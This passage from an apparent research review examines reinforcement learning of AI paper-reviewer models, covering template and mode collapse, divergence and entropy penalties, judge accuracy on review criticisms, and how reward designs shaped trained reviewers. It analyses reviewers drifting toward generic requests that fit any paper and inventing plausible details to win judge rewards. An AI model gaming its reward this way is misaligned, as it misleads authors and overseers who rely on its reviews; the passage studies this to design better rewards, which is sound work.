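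Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for text that still varies between samples for the same input but no longer depends on the input. To detect it, they take a passage of the model's reasoning and calculate the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its prompt, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. With a template, that happens only by chance, or 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64.

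They trained models on planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming. A measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is moderate and concerns reasoning before an answer rather than reviews, but it shows that monitoring the variety of responses to each input can fail to detect that the responses have come to depend less on the input.

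A low diversity score doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer's criticisms are generic. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports review diversity scores of about 0.01 to 0.02 for fine-tuned reviewer models, compared with 0.43 for committees of people. A model with such a low score might still find a different fault in every paper.

### From one paper to many

Most training experiments on mode collapse use mathematics, code or puzzles, and none of those above trained a reviewer. It is therefore an inference that narrowing on one problem leads to repeating a criticism across papers. The inference relies on a language model using the same weights for every paper. An update that makes the baseline request more probable for the translation paper probably makes it somewhat more probable for the next paper too. If the judge also accepts the request for that paper, training reinforces it again.

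A criticism that fits many papers can appear far more often than one that fits a single paper. If the policy writes eight reviews of each of 1,000 papers and makes the baseline request in 40% of those reviews, the request appears 3,200 times. A criticism that fits only one paper, with a 10% chance of appearing in each review of that paper, appears 0.8 times on average. Training can still reinforce the general habit of comparing tables with conclusions, but the policy earns reward for this only when it leads to a correct claim.

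The mathematics experiments support part of this inference. Lochab and colleagues updated their small policy on the same task 300 times, and nobody trains a reviewer that often on one paper. But Yu and colleagues went through their 8,000 training problems only once, so their models can't have lost correct strategies through repeated updates on any one problem. The loss must have carried over between problems through the shared weights.

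Math problems can't test the rest of the inference, because no single solution is correct for thousands of different problems. The bluff in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments is closer to a criticism that fits any paper, because it earned the same reward for every program. *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026) also provides some evidence from open-ended writing. It reports that GRPO made dialogue for language learners severely repetitive in meaning and sentence structure, across both samples and conversation turns.

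### Penalties for drift and bonuses for entropy

The usual defence against collapse is the divergence penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that such a penalty prevents complete collapse. With a penalty of weight τ, the best policy gives output a the probability

p*(a) = p_ref(a) exp(V(a) / τ) / Z

where V(a) is the expected reward, p_ref(a) is the probability under the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every output that was possible under the reference model remains possible.

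The formula also implies that two outputs with equal expected rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. At this optimum, the penalty counters the feedback loop, because the baseline request can't increase its lead over the table criticism merely by starting out more common. Lochab and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, so their results don't show how well it would have worked.

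But the protection disappears quickly once rewards differ. With τ at 0.003, the coefficient that Ryu and colleagues chose, a difference of 0.01 in expected reward multiplies the ratio between two criticisms by about 28. The difference of 0.35 between the request and the table criticism in the earlier example would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰. Actual training stops well before this optimum and GRPO also rescales rewards, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show that a criticism's probability can be guaranteed to be non-zero and still be negligible.

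Sinha and colleagues trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which the complete list of valid answers is known. One task is to propose causal diagrams that fit the results of an experiment. Models trained using GRPO with a divergence penalty found 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5% of the valid answers in three kinds of puzzle. The penalty didn't prevent poor coverage in those runs, though a different penalty weight might have done better.

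Another common defence is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely, whether over right or wrong outputs. In the experiment with three correct answers, the bonus preserved variety among them, but a larger bonus also moved more probability to the 17 wrong answers. When every sample in a group is correct, the reward has no effect and only the bonus changes the policy. In a reviewer, the bonus would make false criticisms more likely along with neglected correct ones.

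Lochab and colleagues also tried the bonus on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They measured Pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. At its best setting, the bonus raised Pass@64 from 81.85% to 82.04%. In a separate comparison, correct solutions were less varied with the bonus than with plain GRPO.

Wang and colleagues argue that both defences can cause template collapse. They sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied within each group. Where rewards varied least, the part of the update that came from rewards was weakest, but the part that came from the divergence penalty and entropy bonus was about as strong as elsewhere. Those two terms therefore dominated the update on these prompts, and Wang and colleagues say the terms erased differences between inputs.

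However, a divergence penalty can push equally hard on every prompt without necessarily pushing towards the same text. It pulls the policy towards what the reference model would write about each paper, which may be quite specific. Their remedy, which skips the prompts whose rewards vary least, provides better support because it improved both dependence on the input and performance across their tasks.

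The same filter would help less with a reviewer that is drifting towards requests. It would drop a group of eight accepted requests, which is useful if the penalty and bonus are doing harm. But the update that favours requests over specific claims comes from the group with four requests, all accepted, and four specific claims, two of them accepted. The filter would tend to keep that group because its rewards vary a great deal.

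### Training methods that preserve variety

Several newer methods change the update itself. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most fine-grained change, adjusting the update for individual tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds its text. Reinforcing a token that was already likely narrows the next-token distribution, while reinforcing a sufficiently unlikely one widens it. Likely tokens appear more often, so the distribution usually narrows overall.

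STARE gives extra weight to the rarest tokens in successful outputs whenever average entropy falls below a target. It kept entropy near the target over thousands of training steps, and accuracy on two mathematics competitions was 4 to 8% higher than with competing methods. A reviewer, however, could produce varied tokens just by wording the same request in many ways.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares complete outputs within a group. It gives each output a target probability proportional to exp(r / α), where r is the output's reward and α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. An added training penalty grows with the squared difference between these targets and the policy's relative probabilities for the same outputs. When every output earns the same reward, GRPO's advantages have no effect, but this penalty still pulls the outputs' probabilities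 towards equality.

On optimization problems such as route planning, the method's solutions averaged 43.9% of the benchmark's reference standard, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Mathematics scores rose by 2.0%. These results measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of greater variety. The method can't restore a criticism that is missing from the group of reviews. If all eight reviews ask for baselines, it only evens out the probabilities of those eight requests.

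UCPO, the remedy from Lochab and colleagues, keeps the total advantage of the correct outputs the same but gives a larger share to the less probable ones. Suppose the judge accepts four reviews, three making a request with a probability of 0.4 and one making a table criticism with a probability of 0.1. With the setting Lochab and colleagues used for language models, the advantage of each request falls by about 9% and the advantage of the table criticism rises by about 26%.

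In the small experiment, UCPO kept the three correct answers about equally likely, and the policy remained almost always correct. In mathematics, its average Pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than GRPO's in three language models. The smallest model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 41.8% to 39.7%, while the other two models' rates hardly changed. UCPO measures rarity by the probability of the exact text, which is a problem for reviews because an oddly worded request for a baseline could count as rare.

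Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the fraction of the group with the same outcome. This would reverse the result for the eight reviews at the start of this section. The request appears in four of the eight, so each accepted request gets a reward of 1 / 0.5 = 2. Each specific claim appears once, so an accepted one gets 1 / 0.125 = 8 and a rejected one gets 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 3, so the advantages are −0.33 for each request, +1.67 for each correct specific claim and −1 for each wrong one. The advantages of the four specific claims add up to +1.33 instead of −2.31.

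On the three kinds of HypoSpace puzzle, this method recovered 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7% of the valid answers, far more than GRPO did. The benefit depended on group size, because a small group gives only a rough estimate of how common an outcome is. On the causal puzzles, the method recovered just 17.6% with groups of four, the size that Taechoyotin and Acuna use for reviews.

To use the method on reviews, designers would also need a reliable way to decide when two differently worded criticisms are the same. Even then, the method counts how often a criticism appears only within the reviews of one paper. If every group contained one baseline request and seven different specific criticisms, the method would treat the request as no more common than the others, even though it appeared in a review of every paper.

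## How often are requests for more experiments judged wrong?

The worked examples assumed that a judge accepts the baseline request 95% of the time. That figure is invented, and the argument depends on it. Several research groups have collected judgements of real review points, which indirectly suggest how often requests for more experiments are judged wrong.

A request for an experiment can be wrong in three ways. A referee of the translation paper might ask for:

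- an experiment that the paper already contains, such as a comparison with random deletion that the authors report in an appendix
- an experiment that would not affect a main claim, such as a test on a ninth language when the conclusion covers only eight
- an experiment that would be invalid or infeasible, such as a comparison with a private system that nobody outside one company can run

Anyone who reads the whole paper can detect the first fault. Detecting the second requires judging what the paper's claims need, and detecting the third often requires experience in the field. Any error rate for requests therefore depends on which of these faults the annotators looked for.

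### What the annotators could detect

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) looked mainly for the first fault. It calls a question misinformed if the submission already answers it, and a weakness misinformed if it is incorrect or contains an incorrect premise about the submission. Fifteen graduate students in AI judged human-written reviews of 40 ICLR submissions. Three students independently scored each point from 1 to 5, and a final score of 1 or 2 counted as misinformed.

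Hyun Ryu, who led that study, also led the work on PaperCritic, a model trained on data from PaperSound-23K, the set of 23,215 labelled ICLR review points. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label these points for substance as well as soundness, so the labels also cover the second fault. But they first removed every point that cited outside work. Referees often cite a published method when they ask for a comparison with it, so the dataset probably lacks many of the most specific requests for baselines.

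Specialists are the best judges of the third fault. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others, at most five per paper, with access to the supplementary files, the authors' code and web search.

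In the fourth source, *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) had 18 experts label the defects in 1,800 AI-written reviews of 50 ICLR papers.

| Annotations | Already in the paper | Would not affect a main claim | Invalid or infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviewScore* | Yes | No | Only if it makes a premise false |
| PaperSound-23K | Yes | Yes, through a severity score | Only if it makes a premise false |
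| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through a significance rating | Yes, through specialist knowledge |
| Duan and Li | Yes | No separate category | No separate category |

None of the main results separates requests for experiments from other criticisms. *ReviewScore* comes closest by distinguishing questions from weaknesses.

### Requests that the paper already answers

The students found that 26.4% of the human referees' questions were misinformed, compared with 15.2% of the weaknesses they listed. If requests for experiments failed as often as questions did, a judge who checked them against the full paper would accept about 74% of requests and about 85% of weaknesses. The invented example assumed acceptance rates of 95% for the request and 60% for the specific criticism. With the students' rates and equal rewards, training would favour weaknesses over requests.

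Questions are only a rough stand-in for requests for experiments, though. "What learning rate did you use?" doesn't ask for an experiment, and the answer is often in the paper. Many requests also appear as weaknesses, such as "the paper lacks an ablation". People also wrote the weaknesses, and they may be better at specific criticism than a small model at the start of training. In PaperCritic's own reviews, the difference was reversed, and comments containing "can you" were sound more often than the rest.

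People can also disagree about whether a paper already answers a request. One paper in the study introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. A referee asked whether ReAct could sample several attempts and take the majority action. Two students gave the question a 2, meaning that the paper largely answers it, and the third gave it a 5. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both gave it a 4, on the grounds that the paper combined ReAct with majority voting only as two separate methods. The students' final label was "misinformed", but a reward based on either model's score would have favored the question.

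Ryu and colleagues tested eight models as judges in *ReviewScore*. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on questions, catching 65% of the misinformed ones, but only 52% of the questions it flagged were misinformed. At those rates it would accept about 67% of all questions, and about 14% of the accepted ones would be misinformed. The models received the main paper's text and tables, but not its figures or appendices. A judge with the same restriction wouldn't see the appendix that contains the comparison with random deletion, so it would reward the request for that comparison.

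Newer models' high agreement with scientists shows little about how many bad requests they would catch, because most of the criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. Of the 908 criticisms that two scientists judged, both called 743 correct and they disagreed on about 129. A judge that called every criticism correct would therefore have agreed with a given scientist about 89% of the time.

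AI reviewers sometimes ask for things that the paper already contains. In 37 of their comments on the AI reviews, the scientists complained that a model had called something missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticized a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper had corrected it with an equation and several lines of explanation. According to Kim and colleagues, these mistakes happen because a model that has read more than it can hold summarizes the material and can lose details it needs.

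### Requests that would change little

The *ReviewScore* percentages leave out the fault that seems most typical of criticisms that fit any paper. Three graduate students first scored review points on ten papers and explained their scores, and Ryu and colleagues used the explanations to sort the poor points into five types. They used two of these types to define a misinformed point. They dropped the other three, which were remarks outside the paper's scope, remarks about minor details and unclear remarks, because usually only one student objected to a given point while the other two thought it raised a fair concern.

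Under the remaining definition, a very general complaint can pass. One referee called a paper's experimental findings "somewhat trivial", which would fit many papers. The annotators scored the complaint 3, 4 and 4 for factual accuracy, so it did not count as misinformed. Both Claude models gave it a 2 and defended the findings as important.

The softer a request is, the fewer claims a judge can check, as another example shows. *ReviewScore* includes a program that breaks a criticism into the premises it needs. A referee had suggested clustering the examples in a paper on prompting and using one prompt instead of several. The program derived the premises that one prompt would reduce computing cost, and that if it did, the trade-off between cost and performance would be interesting to examine. The first could be false, but it is hard to imagine a paper that refutes the second. A simpler version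 of the program concluded that the authors should have run the experiment. Ryu and colleagues rejected that version as unfaithful because the referee had only suggested the experiment.

In PaperSound-23K, GPT-5.4 labelled 55.0% of points sound, 25.9% clearly unsound and 19.1% uncertain. Only 49.2% of the sound points were severe enough to count as substantive. A reward for soundness alone would be just as high for the rest, so a policy could earn full reward by making fair requests that change little and never threaten a main claim.

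The scientists' ratings support the same conclusion. They first decided whether each criticism was correct, and were told to reject it if they had even slight doubt about any part of it. They then rated each correct criticism as significant, marginally significant or not significant, which Kim and colleagues scored as 2, 1 and 0. Finally, they decided whether each criticism they had rated significant or marginally significant had enough evidence. Kim and colleagues averaged the results for each paper and then across papers. They also asked the scientists to pick the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

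| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Correct, fully significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Even for the best human reviewers, only 53% of ratings of correct criticisms were "significant", compared with 66% for the three AI reviewers together. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers avoid padding their reviews with minor requests, because they were told to raise only significant issues and could make at most five criticisms, while human referees had neither restriction. These models also hadn't been trained on a reward for reviewing, so their behaviour doesn't show what such training would do.

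The correctness figures weaken the argument from expected reward in one respect. The AI reviewers had to support each criticism with quotations, and were still correct 82% to 86% of the time. If a policy's specific criticisms succeeded 84% of the time, they would need a reward only about 13% higher to match the expected reward of a request that succeeds 95% of the time. With the invented success rate of 60%, they needed a reward 58% higher. But these AI reviewers were frontier models with tools, while the groups that train reviewers mostly start from much smaller models.

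### Disagreement about importance

A judge that weighs importance would close some of the gap, but people agree less about importance than about correctness. Two scientists gave the same significance rating to 59.9% of criticisms that both had called correct. Some of that agreement would happen by chance because there were only three ratings.

The experts who checked PaperSound-23K similarly agreed more on whether a point was sound than on how severe it was. Three PhD students labelled 226 points on seven papers, and Ryu and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation between experts was 0.640 for soundness and 0.557 for severity. For the combined label, which records whether a point is both sound and substantive, it was 0.597 between experts and 0.624 between GPT-5.4 and the experts. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the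 experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but seven papers are a small sample and all of these correlations are moderate.

The labels may also be biased towards the synthetic review points, because GPT-5.2 wrote those points and GPT-5.4, a model from the same family, labelled both them and the human ones. The published shares imply that GPT-5.4 labelled about 52% of GPT-5.2's points "sound and substantive", compared with about 12% of human points. GPT-5.2 may simply have written better criticisms, since its instructions asked for points of this kind. The agreement figures combine human and synthetic points, so they can't show which explanation is right.

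By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 also labelled at least a third of human referees' points unsound. The students in *ReviewScore* found only 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions misinformed. Both datasets use ICLR reviews from overlapping years. The definitions differ, since a point in PaperSound-23K also counts as unsound if it contradicts knowledge in the field, but some of the difference may be because GPT-5.4 judged more strictly than the students.

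### Requests that a specialist would refuse

Besides their ratings, the scientists could add comments in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 categories. The five largest were:

- ignorance of what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46)
- claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37)
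- repetition of the same points by different AI reviewers (28)
- vague or long-winded criticism without a clear recommendation (24)

A criticism of a particle physics paper from CERN illustrates the largest category. GPT-5.2 objected that the authors had not documented their analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, and asked for the parameter values. The scientist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper, because physicists at CERN keep that information internally and nobody in the field expects authors to publish it.

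According to Kim and colleagues, criticisms in this category are usually accurate by a standard that ignores the discipline's customs. Their examples of what the models demanded are reproducibility, sample size and testing on data unlike the training data. As with baselines, a referee can ask for more of each in almost any empirical paper. A judge that only checks whether the information is missing would accept the CERN criticism. Rejecting it requires knowledge of the field's customs.

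The first two categories contain 100 comments, compared with 37 about things the paper already contained. This suggests that someone who read the paper carefully could identify only a minority of the demands that specialists dislike. But the comments were optional, and scientists wrote them about what annoyed them enough, so we can't use them to estimate what share of requests was wrong. Some comments also concern the tone or severity of a criticism without questioning the request itself.

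### The same criticism from different models

Peer review benefits from reviewers with different perspectives, so Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism. They paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by the other and had GPT-5.4 compare them. A pair matched if both criticisms were about the same fault in the same target, such as a particular figure. The match rate was 20.9% for pairs from different AI models, 3.4% for pairs from different people, and 5.1% for pairs from a person and a model.

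The sixfold difference in matching pairs is partly due to the length of the reviews. Two identical lists of four criticisms match on 4 of their 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match on 9 of 81, or 11%. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8, so the AI figure is close to the highest that such short lists would normally produce, while the human figure is a little under a third of its maximum. After allowing for length, the models still repeated one another far more than people did, but less than six times as much.

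The human figure is also less certain than it looks. In a test on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3.2% of those that were different. Kim and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the error rate is almost as large as the 3.4% they were trying to measure.

Matching criticisms need not be generic. Two models' criticisms would match if both noticed the Finnish scores in the translation paper, or if both asked for more baselines. 74.0% of the AI criticisms also matched a criticism by at least one human reviewer of the same paper, which suggests that many of them concerned real features of the paper. Researchers would have to compare reviews of different papers to find out whether a criticism fits more than one, but each of these pairs comes from reviews of the same paper.

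### Criticisms that only look specific

Duan and Li argue that AI reviews typically fail by mentioning a paper's tables, figures and methods by name but getting them wrong. People who haven't read a paper tend to write something short or visibly generic, whereas a language model that has misread it writes a long, confident review full of invented details.

Three of their six defect categories describe such points. A reviewer makes an information error by misreporting what the paper contains, such as giving the smaller translation system a Finnish score of 17 instead of 27. A point is careless if the reviewer overlooks evidence in the paper, such as the comparison with random deletion in the appendix. A claim about the paper is unsubstantiated if the reviewer doesn't justify it, such as the claim that its eight languages are too similar to support the conclusion. The other three categories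 are a lack of constructive advice, hostile language and biased double standards.

The first two categories can also apply to requests. Duan and Li give the example of a review that faults a paper for not extending to classification with more than two classes, although a section of an appendix covers this. The request is specific and sounds informed, but it has the same fault as a vague request for something the paper already includes.

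Duan and Li's data can't show how common these defects normally are. To get enough examples of each, they told the models to play nine different reviewers, six of whom had instructions to commit a particular kind of defect. One, for instance, tended to misread trends in figures. The experts labelled the defects they found regardless of the role the model had played, but the roles still determined much of what they could find. Duan and Li also chose unusual papers, ones on which the human referees had disagreed strongly.

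The dataset is more informative about how well models judge reviews, which Duan and Li tested on a set of 90. Four language models, each given a prompt with a few examples, caught between 43% and 79% of the defective reviews. GLM 4.7 caught the most but also flagged many good ones, so it classified only 66% of all reviews correctly. TADDLE, a system built for this task, checks claims against the paper with separate tools before a trained model makes the final decision. It classified 90% of all reviews correctly but caught only 75% of the defective ones.

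If the judge cannot distinguish the real Finnish discrepancy from an invented one, a bonus for specific criticisms rewards both, and the invented one is as easy to write as a request for baselines.

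## What trained reviewers learned under different rewards

The argument from expected reward predicts that a reviewer will shift towards making requests when its judge mainly checks for errors. Four research groups have trained reviewers with rewards that depend on the review's text to very different degrees, from not at all to a check of every point. None of them set out to test the prediction or measured how many papers a criticism would fit, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

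### A reward that ignores the text

Zeng and colleagues found that a reward for rating agreement alone produced overly generic reviews. If the human referees gave a paper an average rating of s and the model gives it ŝ, that reward is

exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

A perfect match earns 1, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the gap between the ratings grows. Suppose the referees gave the translation paper an average of 5, and σ is 2 (an invented value). A review that rates the paper 6 earns 0.88, whether its text contains the baseline request, the table criticism or a complaint about a table that doesn't exist.

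Generic reviews are unsurprising under this reward, but their cause differs from the one in the argument. In the argument, specific criticisms are rewarded less because some of them are wrong and the judge rejects them. Under this reward, whether a criticism is correct has no direct effect, and the text matters only if writing it helps the model arrive at a better rating.

The ratings are a closer parallel to criticisms that fit any paper. Most of the human averages lie between 5 and 6, so a rating in that range is safe for almost any paper, much as a request for baselines is. When Zeng and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model first, its ratings clustered around 6. They tried to make the safe rating earn less reward by training on fewer papers with middling averages and more with extreme ones. This helped somewhat, but the model used the full range of ratings only when they also fine-tuned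 it first. They partly blame the starting model, which tended to overrate papers.

To improve the text, they added a judge that compares the model's review with a reference review:

R = 0.5 × R_rule + 0.5 × R_judge

R_rule combines the rating reward with a deduction for each missing part of the required format, and stays between 0 and 1. R_judge is 1 if the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, prefers the new review and 0 if it prefers the reference. Its instructions ask about specific examples and detailed comments, among other things. Another language model then graded the trained reviewers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including these four:

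| Criterion | Fine-tuning only | With R_rule alone | With the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical depth | 3.99 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Actionable insights | 3.97 | 3.90 | 4.12 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Absence of hallucinations | 4.15 | 4.18 | 4.62 |

With R_rule alone, the scores hardly differ from those after fine-tuning, so the rating reward seems to have left the reviews about as generic as imitation had made them.

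The full reward improved the two factual criteria most. A model could score higher on these by learning to read papers more accurately or by learning to make fewer claims that could be false. None of the seven criteria measures whether a comment would fit other papers, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Training was also short, at 15 updates.

### Rewards for kinds of sentence

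The reward that Taechoyotin and Acuna designed depends mostly on what kinds of sentences the review contains. A classifier checks each sentence for eight aspects: criticism, examples, importance and relevance, materials and methods, praise, presentation and reporting, results and discussion, and suggestions. The reward for each aspect is the share of sentences that have it, so a ten-sentence review with four suggestions earns 0.4 for suggestions. The ninth component is METEOR, which measures word overlap with the manuscript.

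A criticism that fits any paper could satisfy all eight aspect rewards, because none depends on the paper or on whether the sentence is true, and errors aren't penalised. One sentence can even satisfy several rewards. A classifier could reasonably label "The method is interesting, but the results would be more convincing if the authors compared it with more baselines" as praise, criticism, methods, results and a suggestion. The table criticism is correct, but it would probably earn less because it would count only as criticism and results.

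The reward in *ProReviewer* has a similar gap. One part of it checks that the review contains at least one weakness, and the baseline request passes that check.

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model, REMOR-U, with equal weights on all nine reward components. It learned to fit more kinds of comment into each sentence. Its eight aspect scores add up to an average of 3.85 labels per sentence, compared with 2.33 after fine-tuning and 1.63 in human reviews. The share of sentences containing praise rose from 26% to 61% and the share with suggestions from 23% to 55%, but the share with criticism rose only from 23% to 31%.

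Taechoyotin and Acuna trained a second model, REMOR-H, with reward weights fitted to human preferences. Criticism had almost no weight in that reward, and its share of the reviews fell to 17%. METEOR had nearly all the weight, and overlap with the manuscript almost tripled, from 0.022 to 0.063. They judged these reviews too long and redundant. *REM-CTX* also reports a trade-off during training between criticism and the rewards for correspondence with outside context.

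The published examples mix generic and specific comments. One high-reward REMOR-U review includes the comment that the experiments "could have been better organized with clearer descriptions", which would fit almost any paper. It also includes a question specific to the paper, about why the results show lower variance for the paper's own method than for others. A REMOR-H review includes a request for "more extensive experiments with different models and datasets", followed by an acknowledgment that the paper already contains some of them. But Taechoyotin and Acuna list that review as a low-reward example, so it is poor evidence that the reward encouraged the request.

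REMOR-U's average reward was more than twice that of human reviews. This shows that GRPO maximised the reward it was given. Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge that experts still need to compare the reviews blind.

### Rewards for format and real references

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, wanted a reward that didn't rely on a language model's opinion of which review is better. They started from a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, skipped fine-tuning, and let the model search a database of about 593,000 computer science papers. Their training algorithm, GSPO, calculates advantages as GRPO does but applies clipping to whole outputs instead of single tokens. The reward has four parts:

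- Resemblance: a scoring model measures how closely the review agrees in meaning with a human review of the same paper.
- Format: the model earns up to 1 for including five required sections and gains or loses 0.5 depending on whether the length is between 2,000 and 10,000 characters.
- Search: the model earns 1 for a small number of searches and loses 1 for none.
- Citations: citations in the text must match the reference list, and every reference must be a paper that the model retrieved.

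Su and colleagues call the check on retrieved papers the hallucination reward. A single reference that fails it costs the whole review 1 point.

The format reward started at 1.4918 out of 1.5 and reached its ceiling within 100 training steps. The hallucination reward started at −0.82 and rose slowly through almost the whole run of about 800 steps. The trained model scored 0.86 on this reward on test papers. If a review with only genuine references earns 1, that score means about 93% of reviews had no invented references.

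Su and colleagues say the difference arises because format is a surface behaviour, while grounding requires the model to check its claims against documents. But the format reward had almost no room to improve. The reward for matching citations to the reference list is a better comparison because it started at −0.93, even lower than the hallucination reward. It reached 0.82 by step 100 and then levelled off. The model therefore learned to make the review consistent with itself much faster than it learned to make the references agree with the search results. An AI reviewer might similarly learn the form of a good criticism before it learns to get the details right.

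However, the hallucination reward checks only the references. The table criticism would pass with the wrong Finnish scores as long as its references were real. A request for a baseline would also pass, and naming a retrieved method would make it look better informed. The reward also calls for roughly two to five references per review, which could favour comparisons with other work over criticisms that point out contradictions within the paper, since those need no references.

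Human annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, but they also preferred the untrained starting model's reviews in 80%. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, as they would be if each system had only 20 comparisons. If so, the gain from training is one comparison.

### Rewarding each criticism

Of the four groups, only Ryu and colleagues use a reward that depends on whether each criticism is true. They reward PaperCritic with the F1 score, which combines precision with coverage of the reference list.

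A review with six points can illustrate what F1 encourages. The judge accepts three of the points, and the review covers three of the six criticisms on the list, so precision, coverage and F1 are all 0.50. The policy then adds a seventh point.

| Seventh point | F1 afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Accepted but not on the list | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| Accepted, and newly covers a listed criticism | 0.62 | +0.12 |

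A listed criticism is therefore worth adding whenever its chance of acceptance is above 25%. With the invented acceptance rates from earlier, the table criticism raises F1 by an average of 0.054 if it is on the list and 0.005 if it isn't. The baseline request raises F1 by 0.030 if it isn't on the list but the judge considers it substantive. To match that gain on average, the table criticism needs about a 51% chance of being on the list. If the judge considers the request insubstantial, adding it always lowers F1.

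The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO for two passes through the training papers. Another 4-billion-parameter model, trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts, judged soundness. A larger model judged substance in two steps, first choosing the main claim that each point attacks and then rating how directly and severely the point threatens it. The larger model also compared the points with the reference list.

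Ryu and colleagues tested the result on 100 further ICLR submissions, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The figures are averages over papers.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 23.0% | 25.6% | 16.6 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1 |

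They also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in other ways, including with a reward for word overlap with a reference review and one based on a judge's preference between whole reviews. The best of these models had an F1 of 23.7. Like PaperCritic's reward, both of these rewards were meant to encourage sound and substantive criticism. But the preference judge gave one verdict on the whole review, and the overlap reward only compared the review's wording with a list of sound and substantive points. PaperCritic's reward checked each point separately, as the grader did, so the comparison may favour PaperCritic.

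PaperCritic's lead over the frontier models is less certain. When Ryu and colleagues resampled the test papers, the 95% interval for its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran from −0.75 to 12.62 points. The lead was larger with a different grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave PaperCritic 44.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 33.3. Seven experts each compared the two models' reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's.

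The policy also improved on papers from fields it hadn't trained on. On 50 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, reinforcement learning raised precision from 40.9% to 76.3% and coverage from 33.3% to 49.7%. The policy could have gained precision in biology or physics by learning criticisms that suit any empirical paper. The rise in coverage is harder to explain that way, because a criticism counted as a match only if it had the same subject and argument as one on that paper's list. But some of the listed criticisms may also be broad.

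### Removing parts of the reward

Ryu and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward removed or replaced.

| Reward | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1 |
| Without coverage | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2 |
| Without the soundness judge | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6 |
| Without the substance judge | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1 |
| Precision counts only matches with the list | 22.3% | 47.5% | 25.7 |

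The model trained without a reward for coverage looks like the one in the argument, since it earned more acceptances while finding few of the known problems. But its low coverage could also come from writing very few criticisms, because a reward for precision alone gives no credit for writing more than one.

The number of points per review would settle this, but Ryu and colleagues report it only for their main models. The test papers have about six listed criticisms each, so coverage of 10.3% means the model matched roughly 0.6 of a criticism per paper. If it wrote one point per paper, the judge accepted that point 65% of the time and nearly every accepted point could have matched a listed criticism, which would make the model a brief but excellent reviewer. If it wrote eight points per paper, the judge accepted about five, and most of those did not match anything on the list, as would probably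 happen with generic criticisms.

The model trained without the soundness judge provides better evidence. It covered about three listed criticisms per paper, but the grader accepted at most about one of its points, since the evaluation kept no more than eight per review. Unless single points often covered several listed criticisms, some points must have matched a sound criticism on the list but also contained something false. This is possible because the matcher compares meaning and specificity but doesn't check truth. The result fits the premise that each added detail is another chance to be wrong, and it suggests that the soundness judge discouraged false details.

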